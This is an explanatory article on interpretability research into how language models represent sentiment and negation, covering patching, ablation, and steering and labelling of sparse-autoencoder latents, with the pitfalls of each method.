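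The k-means direction flips few predictions despite its similarity to the DAS direction, partly because a patch uses d twice, first to measure the difference between the two reviews and then to write that difference into the activations. If the DAS direction is the only one that matters to the model, the k-means direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.82, should have 0.82², or about 67%, of its effect. This predicts a shift of about 32%, compared with the 22% observed. For logistic regression, the same calculation gives 35%, close to the observed 31%. The calculation is rough because the similarities come from the first layer of a larger model.

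Counting flips also exaggerates the gap. A prediction changes only if its shift exceeds 50%, so when the average shift falls from 47% to 22%, most phrases keep their original prediction. A high cosine similarity between two directions therefore doesn't guarantee that they affect the model equally.

DAS may also have overfitted to the templates. When Tigges and colleagues let it use two or three dimensions instead of one, it had more freedom to fit the templates but flipped fewer treebank phrases (49.0% and 39.4%). They name overfitting as a danger of the method.

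### Sentiment stored at commas

Patching shows that changing activations along the sentiment direction can change the model's judgement. To see how much the model depends on the direction, Tigges and colleagues ablated it in Pythia-2.8B by replacing each token's projection onto it with the average projection. They used treebank reviews that contained at least one comma and the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, compared with 50% for chance.

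| Ablated component | Positions | Accuracy afterwards | Loss of logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction (DAS) | All tokens | 62% | 71% |
| Random directions | All tokens | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| Sentiment direction (DAS) | Commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Whole residual stream | Commas only | 81% | 17% |

Removing the sentiment direction from every token in every layer eliminated 38 of the 50 percentage points by which the model's accuracy exceeded chance. On longer IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 100% to 57%. Random directions are a rather easy baseline, because activations vary little along a typical random direction and removing it would hardly disturb any task. A stricter control would remove a direction with as much variation as the sentiment direction but that represents something else, such as the review's topic.

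More surprisingly, removing the sentiment direction at commas, which have no polarity of their own, caused an 18-point drop. Replacing the whole residual stream at the commas with an average caused a barely larger drop, so nearly everything the commas contributed to this task lay along the sentiment direction.

Tigges and colleagues call this pattern the summarization motif. The model collects the sentiment of a phrase at a comma, a full stop or a noun such as "movie", and later positions read it from that token. They studied it further with stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Jack feels very". They patched the value vectors, which hold what attention copies from a position, and froze the attention weights so that the model could not shift its attention to other tokens. Patching only the phrases about parties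 reduced the logit difference by 38%, patching only the commas and full stops reduced it by 37%, and patching everything reduced it by 75%.

The effect of patching the full stops, relative to patching the phrases themselves, grew as more irrelevant text followed the phrases. The ratio was 0.29 with no irrelevant text and 1.15 with 22 irrelevant tokens.

A list of strong words leaves this information out. As in the earlier invented example, commas can have a low average activation even if those that follow an opinion activate strongly. Someone might also dismiss a few commas near the top of a ranking as noise. To find the pattern, one could rank passages by the activation at the comma and check whether the preceding clauses express an opinion.

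### "Fail" and "doubt" change sign

The same direction helps show how negation affects a word's polarity. Tigges and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." In the first few layers, the activations at "fail" and "doubt" were negative and the activation at "like" was positive. In later layers, all three had the opposite sign. A general drift of activations towards one end could not explain this, because some became positive while another became negative.

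They then measured how much the activation at the negated word changed between the first and tenth layers in 27 such examples. Its sign changed in 96% of the examples with the k-means and DAS directions, and in all of them with logistic regression. The median change was between 69% and 107% of the original activation. In the 2023 version, the sign changed less often with two other methods (78% and 89%).

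So the same direction can represent word polarity in an early layer and something closer to polarity in context a few layers later. A token ranking may not reveal the difference, because it averages over every occurrence of "fail", and most aren't negated, so "fail" could still appear among the most negative tokens in the late layers.

### Does negation happen in the middle or at the end?

Two later studies of GPT-2 Small differ on which of its 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, handle negation. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched one layer at a time in sentence pairs and measured the effect with a probe on the final layer. Swapping positive and negative words had the strongest effect in the earliest layers. Changing the context, including through simple negation and sarcasm, most often had its strongest effect at layer 11. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total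 effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39%, and layers 0 to 3 for 15%.

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, found that the attention heads with the most influence on negation were concentrated in layers 4 to 6. An attention head is one of the parallel units within a layer's attention part. They used 12,000 pairs of statements, such as claims about what someone can and cannot do. Their score compares the log-probability of the same target word t after the affirmative statement and after the negated one:

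NES = log P(t | affirmative) − log P(t | negated)

Al Mofael and colleagues replaced only the attention output, which shows where information from "not" arrives, whereas Hatua replaced a layer's activations, which also contain what earlier layers added. If the patch includes the position the probe uses, replacing the activations at layer 11 gives the probe almost the whole representation of the other sentence, wherever the model computed it.

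Hatua's results suggest that this is at least part of the explanation. Some of the "contextual" tests only swap one word for another, such as "incredible" for "abysmal", and these also peaked at layer 11, so a late peak can't be specific to context. The same kind of swap peaked at layer 0 in the separate test of word polarity.

The tasks also differ. Al Mofael and colleagues studied facts and abilities and measured the next word, whereas Hatua measured sentiment. Al Mofael and colleagues treat a positive NES as a failure to understand negation, but if t is the true completion, a model that handles negation correctly should make t less likely after "not", and the score should be positive. This matters more for interpreting what the heads do than for locating them. On 360 more natural sentence pairs, ablating the heads changed the average score only from 0.762 to 0.755, and in the opposite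 direction from before.

Both locations can be right if attention in the middle layers combines "not" with the word it negates and the result stays in the residual stream. This would fit the sign changes that Tigges and colleagues observed after a few layers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly reports that attention in the middle layers moves information from "not" to the negated concept and builds a negated representation, while some heads in late layers promote the answer that would be right without the negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe attention heads and MLP neurons that suppress the original answer and promote an alternative. When the suppression is too weak, the model can repeat the original answer. These studies concern factual questions, so the same components may not handle "not superb".

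### A direction for negation itself

The model may also represent negation separately from sentiment. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* tested this in six open models with sentence pairs that differ only in grammatical polarity, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". The difference between the average activations of 150 negated and 150 affirmative sentences gave a negation direction. The researchers added this direction to the source sentence, or subtracted it, while the model translated the sentence.

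For English sentences, adding the direction produced a correctly negated translation in 87% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Subtracting it removed the negation in 77% to 95%. Random directions typically had no success. A direction from English sentences also worked on French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences, though success at adding negation ranged from 48% to 100%. The directions from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.82.

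A single SAE latent could do almost as well. The chosen latents in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 9B changed the polarity in at least 91% of cases in each of the four languages. The Gemma latent is mainly active at words such as "not", so its list of top tokens would contain no sentiment words. Yet its direction can turn "happy with the price" into "not happy with the price". A model could therefore compute polarity in context by combining one feature for the word with another for the negation, and neither feature's list would show the result.

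The effect was strong in the early to middle layers of most of the models, which agrees better with Al Mofael and colleagues than with Hatua. But the researchers chose the layer for their main experiments from between 10% and 55% of the model's depth, so those experiments can't rule out that late layers are important. They also built the direction from explicit markers such as "not". It did reverse 68% of 44 Chinese sentences whose negation the models had translated with words like "unwilling", but the study did not cover verbs such as "fail" and "lack".

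### Can a patch create the effect it measures?

All these interventions assume that if changing a direction changes the output, the model normally uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong. They give the example of a tiny network that copies a number x from its input to its output. Its three hidden units and its output y are

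h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The third unit carries x to the output. The first unit also contains x but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. For x = 1, h is (1, 0, 1), and for x = 5, it is (5, 0, 5). Patching v from the second case into the first gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This exactly matches the output for x = 5, although neither unit in v normally carries the signal. The disconnected unit's activation differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant unit.

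Ablation does not prevent this. Setting the projection of (1, 0, 1) onto v to zero gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0, as if v had carried the whole signal.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a text in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, and the correct next word is "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name came first, and measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction removes the preference, and a larger one makes the model prefer the wrong name on average.

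| What they patched in layer 8 | Hidden units of the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the effect. Patching all the hidden units even made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. An MLP is especially vulnerable to this problem because it converts 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions cannot affect the output. The residual stream is safer, since everything that earlier layers contribute at a position must pass through it.

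Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the patch in the MLP made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A large change in logits can mean little, since reducing a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the preference without changing the answer. They also object that in a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts.

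Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test for illusions also rejects genuine directions. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. They remove the part of the third unit's direction that cannot affect the output, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

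This result depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is only about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5, so the direction passes. But v then passes too, because the part of it that can affect the output points in the same direction. The example therefore shows that the test can't always separate genuine directions from misleading ones, but not that it rejects genuine ones.

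Nanda and Geiger both worked on the sentiment study but took opposite sides in this disagreement, with Nanda co-writing the criticism and Geiger the reply. Several things suggest that the study's sentiment direction is genuine. The study patched the residual stream, where both sides agree that the method works better. The DAS direction also flipped 53.5% of predictions on a kind of text it was not fitted to. K-means and logistic regression, which never use the model's output, found similar directions that had some effect. At the commas, replacing the whole residual stream did as much damage as removing the sentiment direction, whereas in the misleading MLP case, replacing the whole activation did none.

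The size of the effect is less certain. DAS looks for the direction with the greatest influence on the output, so the direction it finds may owe some of its influence to a dormant part, along which the model's activations rarely vary. Repeating the treebank patch without any such part would help to measure how much it contributes.

### Ablating emotion latents in newer models

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, applied similar tests to SAE latents in seven Gemma and Llama models. They used 9,870 texts in which people described events and reported their own emotion. Each prompt ended with "the emotion implied is:", and the model chose among anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust.

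They selected latents partly by their effect. For each emotion, they zeroed each of the latents most active at the final token and measured the change in that emotion's logit. They kept latents that affected some emotions much more than others, then looked for the smallest group that had most of the combined effect. This left an average of 251 latents per model, or about 3.3 per layer for each emotion.

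In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the selected latents in a single layer changed fewer than 20% of the model's correct answers in the earliest layers with such latents, but around 80% in the final layers. Fear had the fewest latents per layer and the strongest effects. Disgust depended on more latents with weaker effects, and these often overlapped with the latents for anger. When Shu and colleagues copied disgust activations into texts about other emotions, the model often answered "anger" instead.

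The overlap may partly reflect the texts, since people who describe something disgusting are often angry about it. The increase towards the final layers could occur because the late latents represent the emotion in the text, or because they represent the answer word that the model is about to produce. Testing the same latents with a different question about the same text would help distinguish these explanations.

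The choice of position also matters for interpreting these latents. Shu and colleagues selected them at the final token, which is a colon in every prompt. A latent that is active there may not be active at "terrified" or "disgusting" earlier in the text, so an emotion latent that strongly affects the answer could have no emotion words among its top-activating tokens, as with the summaries at commas.

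Shu and colleagues also tested whether the latents in one layer pass information to those in the next. After ablating the earlier group, they restored the later group to its normal activations. This recovered 73% to 105% of the lost logit for fear and 51% to 75% for disgust, depending on the model. Much of the earlier latents' effect therefore passes through the later ones, so adding the layers' separate effects together would count some of it twice.

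### Are praise and blame two ends of one direction?

Tigges and colleagues describe positive and negative sentiment as opposite ends of a single direction. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, questions this after patching experiments on three small models, using short scenarios that contain good or bad news. Negative sentiment had its main effect in early layers and positive sentiment in middle to late layers. Venkatesh suggests that the two are separate processes, which researchers could monitor or change independently.

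Venkatesh also offers a simpler explanation. Bad news often contains distinctive words such as "rejected", "failed" and "denied", which a model can recognise without much context, while good news may require more. The order would then depend on the scenarios. Pairs that express both kinds of news with equally obvious words, or without obvious words, could test this.

Hollowell found the opposite order with a different method. It multiplies each layer's activations by the output matrix to see how highly the model ranks the word for an emotion. In Gemma 2 27B, the typical positive word entered the top 10,000 one or two layers before the typical negative word. Positive words ranked higher in early layers and negative words in late ones, and this was also true of models without assistant training. The two sets of words did not differ detectably in frequency.

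The methods measure different things, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Patching shows where a change in the activations affects the output, while Hollowell's method shows when the activations begin to favour a particular word. Neither order rules out a single direction, because a model could write negative values to it in early layers and positive values later. A more direct test would ablate the direction Tigges and colleagues found and check whether this impairs the model's recognition of good news and bad news equally.

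## When a feature's effect on output differs from its top tokens

A feature's top-activating tokens show when it is active, but they may not show how it affects the model's output. In an SAE, a latent's activation and its effect depend on separate weights, so it can be active at "superb" while its direction makes "performance" more likely.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly in sentences about business and competition but steers the model towards the subject of war. Such a feature could help the model complete phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which would explain why its inputs and outputs differ. The labels for GPT-2 latent 2961 describe evaluative adjectives, but the latent promotes "reputation" and "knack", so it may help complete phrases in the same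 way.

### How to calculate the promoted tokens

A latent promotes the tokens with the highest values of u_t · d and suppresses those with the lowest, where u_t is the row for token t in W_U, the matrix that produces the logits. For example, suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) and the rows of W_U are (1, 2) for "reputation", (2, 0) for "superb" and (−1, −1) for "events". The products are 2.2, 1.2 and −1.4, so the latent promotes "reputation" more than "superb" and suppresses "events".

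Researchers often rescale d first, in the way the model rescales the residual stream just before the output matrix:

w = W_U LayerNorm(d)

This is an approximation, because the model rescales the whole residual stream and not d alone.

A larger problem is that the calculation ignores later layers. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model whose five most promoted tokens are all versions of "primary". When they added a large multiple of its direction, the model produced "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The direction apparently represents the current word, which later layers use to predict the next one. Similarly, an early latent for "superb" could promote "superb" in the calculation but "performance" in the model's actual output.

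Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels based on this calculation described a feature's effects better in later layers than in early ones. They also point out that the calculation can describe only what tokens can express. For instance, there may be no suitable words for a feature that tracks position in a text.

They instead measure the feature's effect on output directly. They run the model on 32 random passages with and without the feature set to a high value, and average the change in each token's logit. This includes the feature's effects through later layers, though the result can depend on the passages and value chosen.

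### The steering formula

Steering can show what a feature does to whole texts. Its formula is

h' = h + c·d

Here h is the original vector, d is the direction vector of length 1, and c is the strength. The projection onto d changes from d · h to d · h + c. A negative c subtracts the direction.

Ablating an SAE latent by setting it to zero has no effect where the latent is inactive, but steering with c = −500 subtracts the same amount of the direction everywhere, which can push the projection far below any value it normally has.

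How strong a given c is depends on the length of h. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured average lengths of about 1,577 in a Qwen3 model, 772 in a Gemma 2 model and 35 in a Llama 3.1 model. Their main strengths went up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively, or 63%, 52% and 29% of those lengths. Other researchers express strength as a multiple of the latent's own activation, so a strength of 10 in one study may not be comparable to a strength of 10 in another.

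### Labels based on outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels based on top-activating passages with labels based on promoted tokens and on measured logit changes. They covered about 12,000 SAE latents and neurons in four models and tested every label in two ways.

For the input-based test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first five have a higher average activation. For the output-based test, a judge reads the label and three sets of steered texts, one from the feature itself and two from random features. The label passes if the judge picks the right set. A judge guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

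Labels based on passages generally did better on the input-based test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output-based test, often by large margins. Combining all three kinds of evidence gave the best results. On Gemma 2, the combined labels scored 6% to 10% higher than the best single method on both tests. Huang and colleagues had already found that labels based on activations were little help in choosing neurons that affect behaviour. These results suggest that the evidence used to write the labels is part of the problem.

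But both tests are lenient. A latent that detects only "superb" could pass the input-based test with the label "positive sentiment", because one of the five positive sentences might well contain "superb". It could also pass the output-based test by making the model repeat "superb", since the texts from two random features would probably fit the label worse.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma latents. The labels were similar for 41 latents. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. For another 23, the label based on promoted tokens was a more general version of the other, and for the remaining 13 the labels had no clear relation. All 100 latents had passed both tests, so a random sample would probably show less agreement.

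Promoted tokens can help find inputs for a latent that seems never to activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such latents and tried up to 1,600 prompts for each, built from its promoted and suppressed tokens or from labels based on them. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents and 9.1% of the MLP latents. Many of these needed only one token after the start-of-text marker, so the corpus used to make the original lists had evidently missed some simple inputs.

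Labels can also come entirely from steered text. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered a Gemma 3 model with one latent at a time, in both directions, on 12 prompts. They gave a language model the 72 resulting texts and 36 unsteered ones and asked it to describe the most consistent change, then checked the descriptions by hand. Some latents made the writing more formal, childlike or gritty. A list of single tokens might not reveal these qualities because they are properties of a whole text.

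### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues wanted to know which latents are worth steering with. They gave each latent two scores, both of which use its 20 most promoted tokens. The input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that are also among these 20:

S_in = (top-activating tokens that are also promoted) / (all top-activating tokens)

The output score measures whether steering really promotes them. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without strong steering. Let p be the probability of whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest, r that token's rank, and V the size of the vocabulary. Then

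P = (1 − r/V) p

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

For example, if steering makes "hair" the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8. V is very large, so a token's rank has little effect on the score unless the token is far down the list.

They scored 6,800 latents from two Gemma 2 models, 100 chosen at random from each layer. In the first half of the layers, input scores were typically high and output scores close to zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few latents scored high on both.

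This follows partly from the definitions. A latent can score highly on both scores only if it is active at a word and makes the same word, or a close variant, likely to come next. Text rarely repeats a word immediately, so a latent that helps with prediction will usually promote something else. A low input score therefore doesn't mean the top-activating tokens are misleading. A latent that is active only at "superb" and promotes only "performance" would have an input score of zero, although its top tokens describe its input perfectly.

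The few latents with high values of both were poor for steering. One had "contact" at the top of its promoted tokens, and steering with it produced text full of the word "lenses". A sentiment latent with "superb" and "brilliant" at the top of both lists might likewise produce mostly the words that go with them, even though it looks like the ideal candidate.

Arad and colleagues report that choosing latents by output score makes steering two to three times better. They used a benchmark called AxBench, in which a language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 for containing the intended concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. These are the averages for Gemma 2 9B:

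| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, originally published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Selecting latents by output score clearly helps, but by less than the headline two- to threefold gain suggests. That gain is relative to the originally published result. Compared with the paper's own rerun, selection improved the score by 86% in layer 20 and by 21% in layer 31. The averages with selection also leave out every concept whose latent had a low output score, while the other methods' averages include those concepts.

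### Labels from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved steering by changing the source of the labels to the topic tags, such as "baseball", that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each latent, they predicted that a post had a certain tag if the latent was active on more than a threshold share of the post's tokens. They then looked for the latents and tags that matched best.

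Their measure of a match is a modified F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct predictions of the tag, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed posts. With their settings, w is about 10 for a tag that 1% of posts have, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. After removing rare tags and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches for each forum.

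In two layers of Gemma 2 9B, steering with these latents came close to the LoRA result in the table above, though prompting still did better. Dropping the output-score requirement made only a modest difference, which surprised Jørgensen and Hansen because they were then choosing latents purely by when they were active. The chosen latents also beat random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so part of the improvement came from choosing better latents. The method failed on a Llama model, so it may not generalize.

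The result seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that a latent's effect in steering is hard to predict from its activations, possibly because the two studies used activations differently. The lowest threshold that Jørgensen and Hansen tried required a latent to be active on 5% of a post's tokens. A latent that is active only at "superb", which might occur once in a 200-token review, would not reach it. Their method favours latents that stay active throughout a text about a topic, and those may be more useful for steering than detectors of single words.

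Researchers could apply the same method to sentiment by replacing the tags with star ratings. Comparing favourable with unfavourable reviews would prevent a latent that activates on reviews in general from scoring well.

### A grid of strengths and directions

Researchers often check a latent's label by steering with that latent alone at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this is one cell of a larger grid. Its columns are steering strengths, and its rows are a single latent, several latents together, and random directions that change the activations by a similar amount.

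Researchers studied how small chat models answer questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?" Qwen3-1.7B tended to use words such as "consciousness" and "reality" in its answers. The researchers looked for latents that were more active in these answers than in recipes and car-repair instructions, and labelled each latent based on the answers that activated it most.

One latent was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because many of its top examples began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used it to steer Qwen on eight questions about the model's identity and collected 96 answers at each steering strength. Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number, relative to the same ratio for unsteered answers. An answer counts as intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and more than 60% of its words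 are different.

| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged by the standard detector | Lexical diversity | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Subtracting the latent made disclaimers rarer, but so did adding it, which would not be expected if the latent produced disclaimers. At +500, the model instead adopted a contemplative voice, with phrases like "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes how the latent behaves at ordinary activations but not its full effect.

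The original label may also have been poor. Claude labelled the latent twice more from its top examples, and both labels described personal reflection without mentioning disclaimers. A contemplative voice fits that description well. Also, only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact, and most of the others drifted into repeating phrases.

The same experiment on Gemma 2 2B gave much cleaner text than on Qwen, where the output was mostly incoherent. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share with a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. Diversity was almost unchanged, and 88.9% of the answers were intact. The result is less surprising than the Qwen one, however, because the researchers were subtracting the latent, which one would expect from its label to reduce disclaimers. Most answers also still contained a disclaimer alongside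 the "we".

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how common such changes of voice are. They tested 50 Qwen latents with a rule fixed in advance, and it flagged one, whose output was single words separated by commas. The rule also missed the disclaimer latent. Qwen's text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its voice, so the test was unlikely to find a change of voice without repetition.

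### Three latents together

They then combined the disclaimer latent with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder and the cosmos. At −500, subtracting any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact. Subtracting all three produced text laid out like a recipe but filled with invented codes, such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)". Five other sets of three latents never produced such codes in 360 texts, although they damaged the writing in other ways.

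Subtracting three directions is also a larger change than subtracting one. The squared length of their sum is 3 plus twice the sum of their pairwise overlaps:

‖d₁ + d₂ + d₃‖² = 3 + 2(−0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110) ≈ 3.66

The sum therefore has a length of about 1.91, and subtracting it at a strength of 500 is like subtracting one direction at about 955. A fairer comparison is with a single latent, or a random direction, at −1,000:

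| Subtracted from Qwen's activations | Strength | Texts with invented codes | Flagged by the standard detector | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three latents | −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Philosophy latent | −1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions | −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |

The random directions changed the vectors by a similar amount, as measured by the vectors' length and their angle to the originals. They did damage but almost never produced the codes, so the size of the change can't explain the codes. The comparison with the single latent is less certain because the counts are small. In Llama, subtracting one latent at a matched strength did about as much damage as subtracting three, while random directions did much less.

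Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen infer that the three latents are jointly necessary for filling a text with sensible content, but the steering formula makes this hard to establish. They chose the latents for being more active in introspective answers than in recipes, so the latents probably contribute little to recipes. Subtracting a fixed amount could have broken the recipes by pushing the activations to values the model never normally encounters. Setting all three latents to zero would better test whether recipes depend on them.

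### Damage that detectors miss

The standard detector in these experiments flags a text if it is shorter than 20 characters or repeats one word at least six times, or one character more than 20 times, in a row. It misses text that repeats whole phrases. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added all three latents at +500, 89% of recipes and repair instructions contained words from the philosophy group. The detector flagged none of them, although lexical diversity was only 0.35 and no text was intact.

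Another common check is the probability that the unsteered model assigns to the steered text. This can wrongly favour repetitive text over fluent text in an unexpected voice, because repeated phrases are easier to predict. Steering doesn't always damage the text, though. In Llama, adding one latent at +10 brought its vocabulary into 50% to 80% of the recipes and instructions, and 83% of them were intact.

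### An equivalent test for sentiment

None of these latents was a sentiment feature. To run a similar test on a latent labelled "positive sentiment", researchers could steer it at several positive and negative strengths while the model continues favourable, unfavourable and neutral openings, such as "The film was superb because", "The film was dreadful because" and "The film lasts two hours and". People would rate the polarity and intensity of each continuation separately, without knowing how it was steered.

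If the latent represents polarity, adding it should make all three kinds of continuation more favourable, and subtracting it should make them less so. If it represents intensity, adding it should make praise warmer and criticism harsher. If it only represents the word "superb", the text may fill up with "superb" or words that often follow it. The researchers would also need to test random directions of matched size. They would need to measure lexical diversity too, because a text with "wonderful" in every sentence could get a high polarity rating even though the model has stopped writing a review.

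He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, steered sentiment with SAE latents. They used 10,000 artificial film reviews to find the latents that best separate praise from criticism, then trained a steering vector restricted to a small number of them. A language model judged that the steered text had the intended positive sentiment in 63.2% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, 52.8% for Gemma 2 2B and 48.5% for Gemma 2 9B. Lexical diversity rose slightly, so crude repetition is unlikely to explain these results. The experiment shows that a few latents together can change sentiment, but it doesn't validate a label for any one of them, because the training adjusted the whole combination to produce the effect.

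### When steering or removal has no effect

Suppose two latents each add 5 to a model's preference for favourable words, and the model writes praise whenever the total is above 4. Removing either latent leaves 5, so the model still writes praise. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Feature splitting makes this redundancy likely. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking only the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer, and that latents whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well.

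The steering strength may also be too low to change the output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how much steering each latent needed before the output changed. In a 9B model, 2.7% of latents in layer 20 and 46% in layer 36 did not respond at any strength tested. Some of them might have responded if the range had been wider.

This may help explain why studies disagree about steering in late layers. Arad and colleagues found that the best latents for steering were in those layers. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found that steering in late layers of Llama 3.1 8B tended to have little influence, and Danilov and colleagues left out layer 29 of their 34-layer model for the same reason. Arad and colleagues chose the best strength for each latent, which would matter most where latents need stronger steering. They also counted promoted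 tokens, which a late latent can affect directly, while the others looked for broader changes in the text.

### When steering seems to confirm the label

Steering can also appear to confirm a label that is wrong. Ronge and colleagues examined a Llama latent labeled "references to coffee" that also activated on "coffin". The unsteered model continued "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the" with "coffin". When they subtracted the latent, the model wrote about a casket instead. The latent seems to represent the word fragment "coff". If they had used only prompts about coffee, subtracting the latent would probably have made the model mention coffee less often, and the label would have looked correct.

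Labels also failed to distinguish latents from one another. Three Llama latents in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but different effects. A latent's effect could also change with steering strength. The unsteered model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. With a latent for tennis, it chose soccer at a strength of 1 and wrote about tennis only at 2. A researcher who stopped at 1 might have concluded that the latent represents sport in general.

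Ronge and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate problems, so the cases don't show how often steering misleads. Some latents behaved as labelled. Steering with one labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" turned the opening "The best thing that ever happened to me was" into a melancholy story. This is good evidence that the latent can shift the mood of the output against that of the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the latent represents sadness in particular or negative sentiment in general. Steering a complaint about a rude waiter could help distinguish the two, since a latent for sadness should make the complaint more sorrowful, while one for negative sentiment could just as well make it angrier.

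A more basic problem is that a model can satisfy a judge by using related words. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, and some of their examples fit this. Steered with a latent for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but added a warning about excessive drinking, which earned full marks for containing the concept. Steered with a latent for posters, it reviewed a symphony concert as if the music consisted of posters. Steering with a latent for "positive sentiment" could likewise make a model use "wonderful" repeatedly without giving a more favourable verdict.

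To test whether steering a latent changes the opinion expressed or only the wording, researchers can remove the latent's promoted and top-activating words from the steered text and have people judge the opinion that remains. They can also measure something other than wording, as Sofroniew and colleagues did when they found that steering with emotion vectors changed which activities Claude preferred. For a sentiment latent, the model could read a mixed review, with steering applied only to the review's tokens, and then choose how many stars the reviewer gave, since repeating "superb" and "brilliant" would not help it choose a number.
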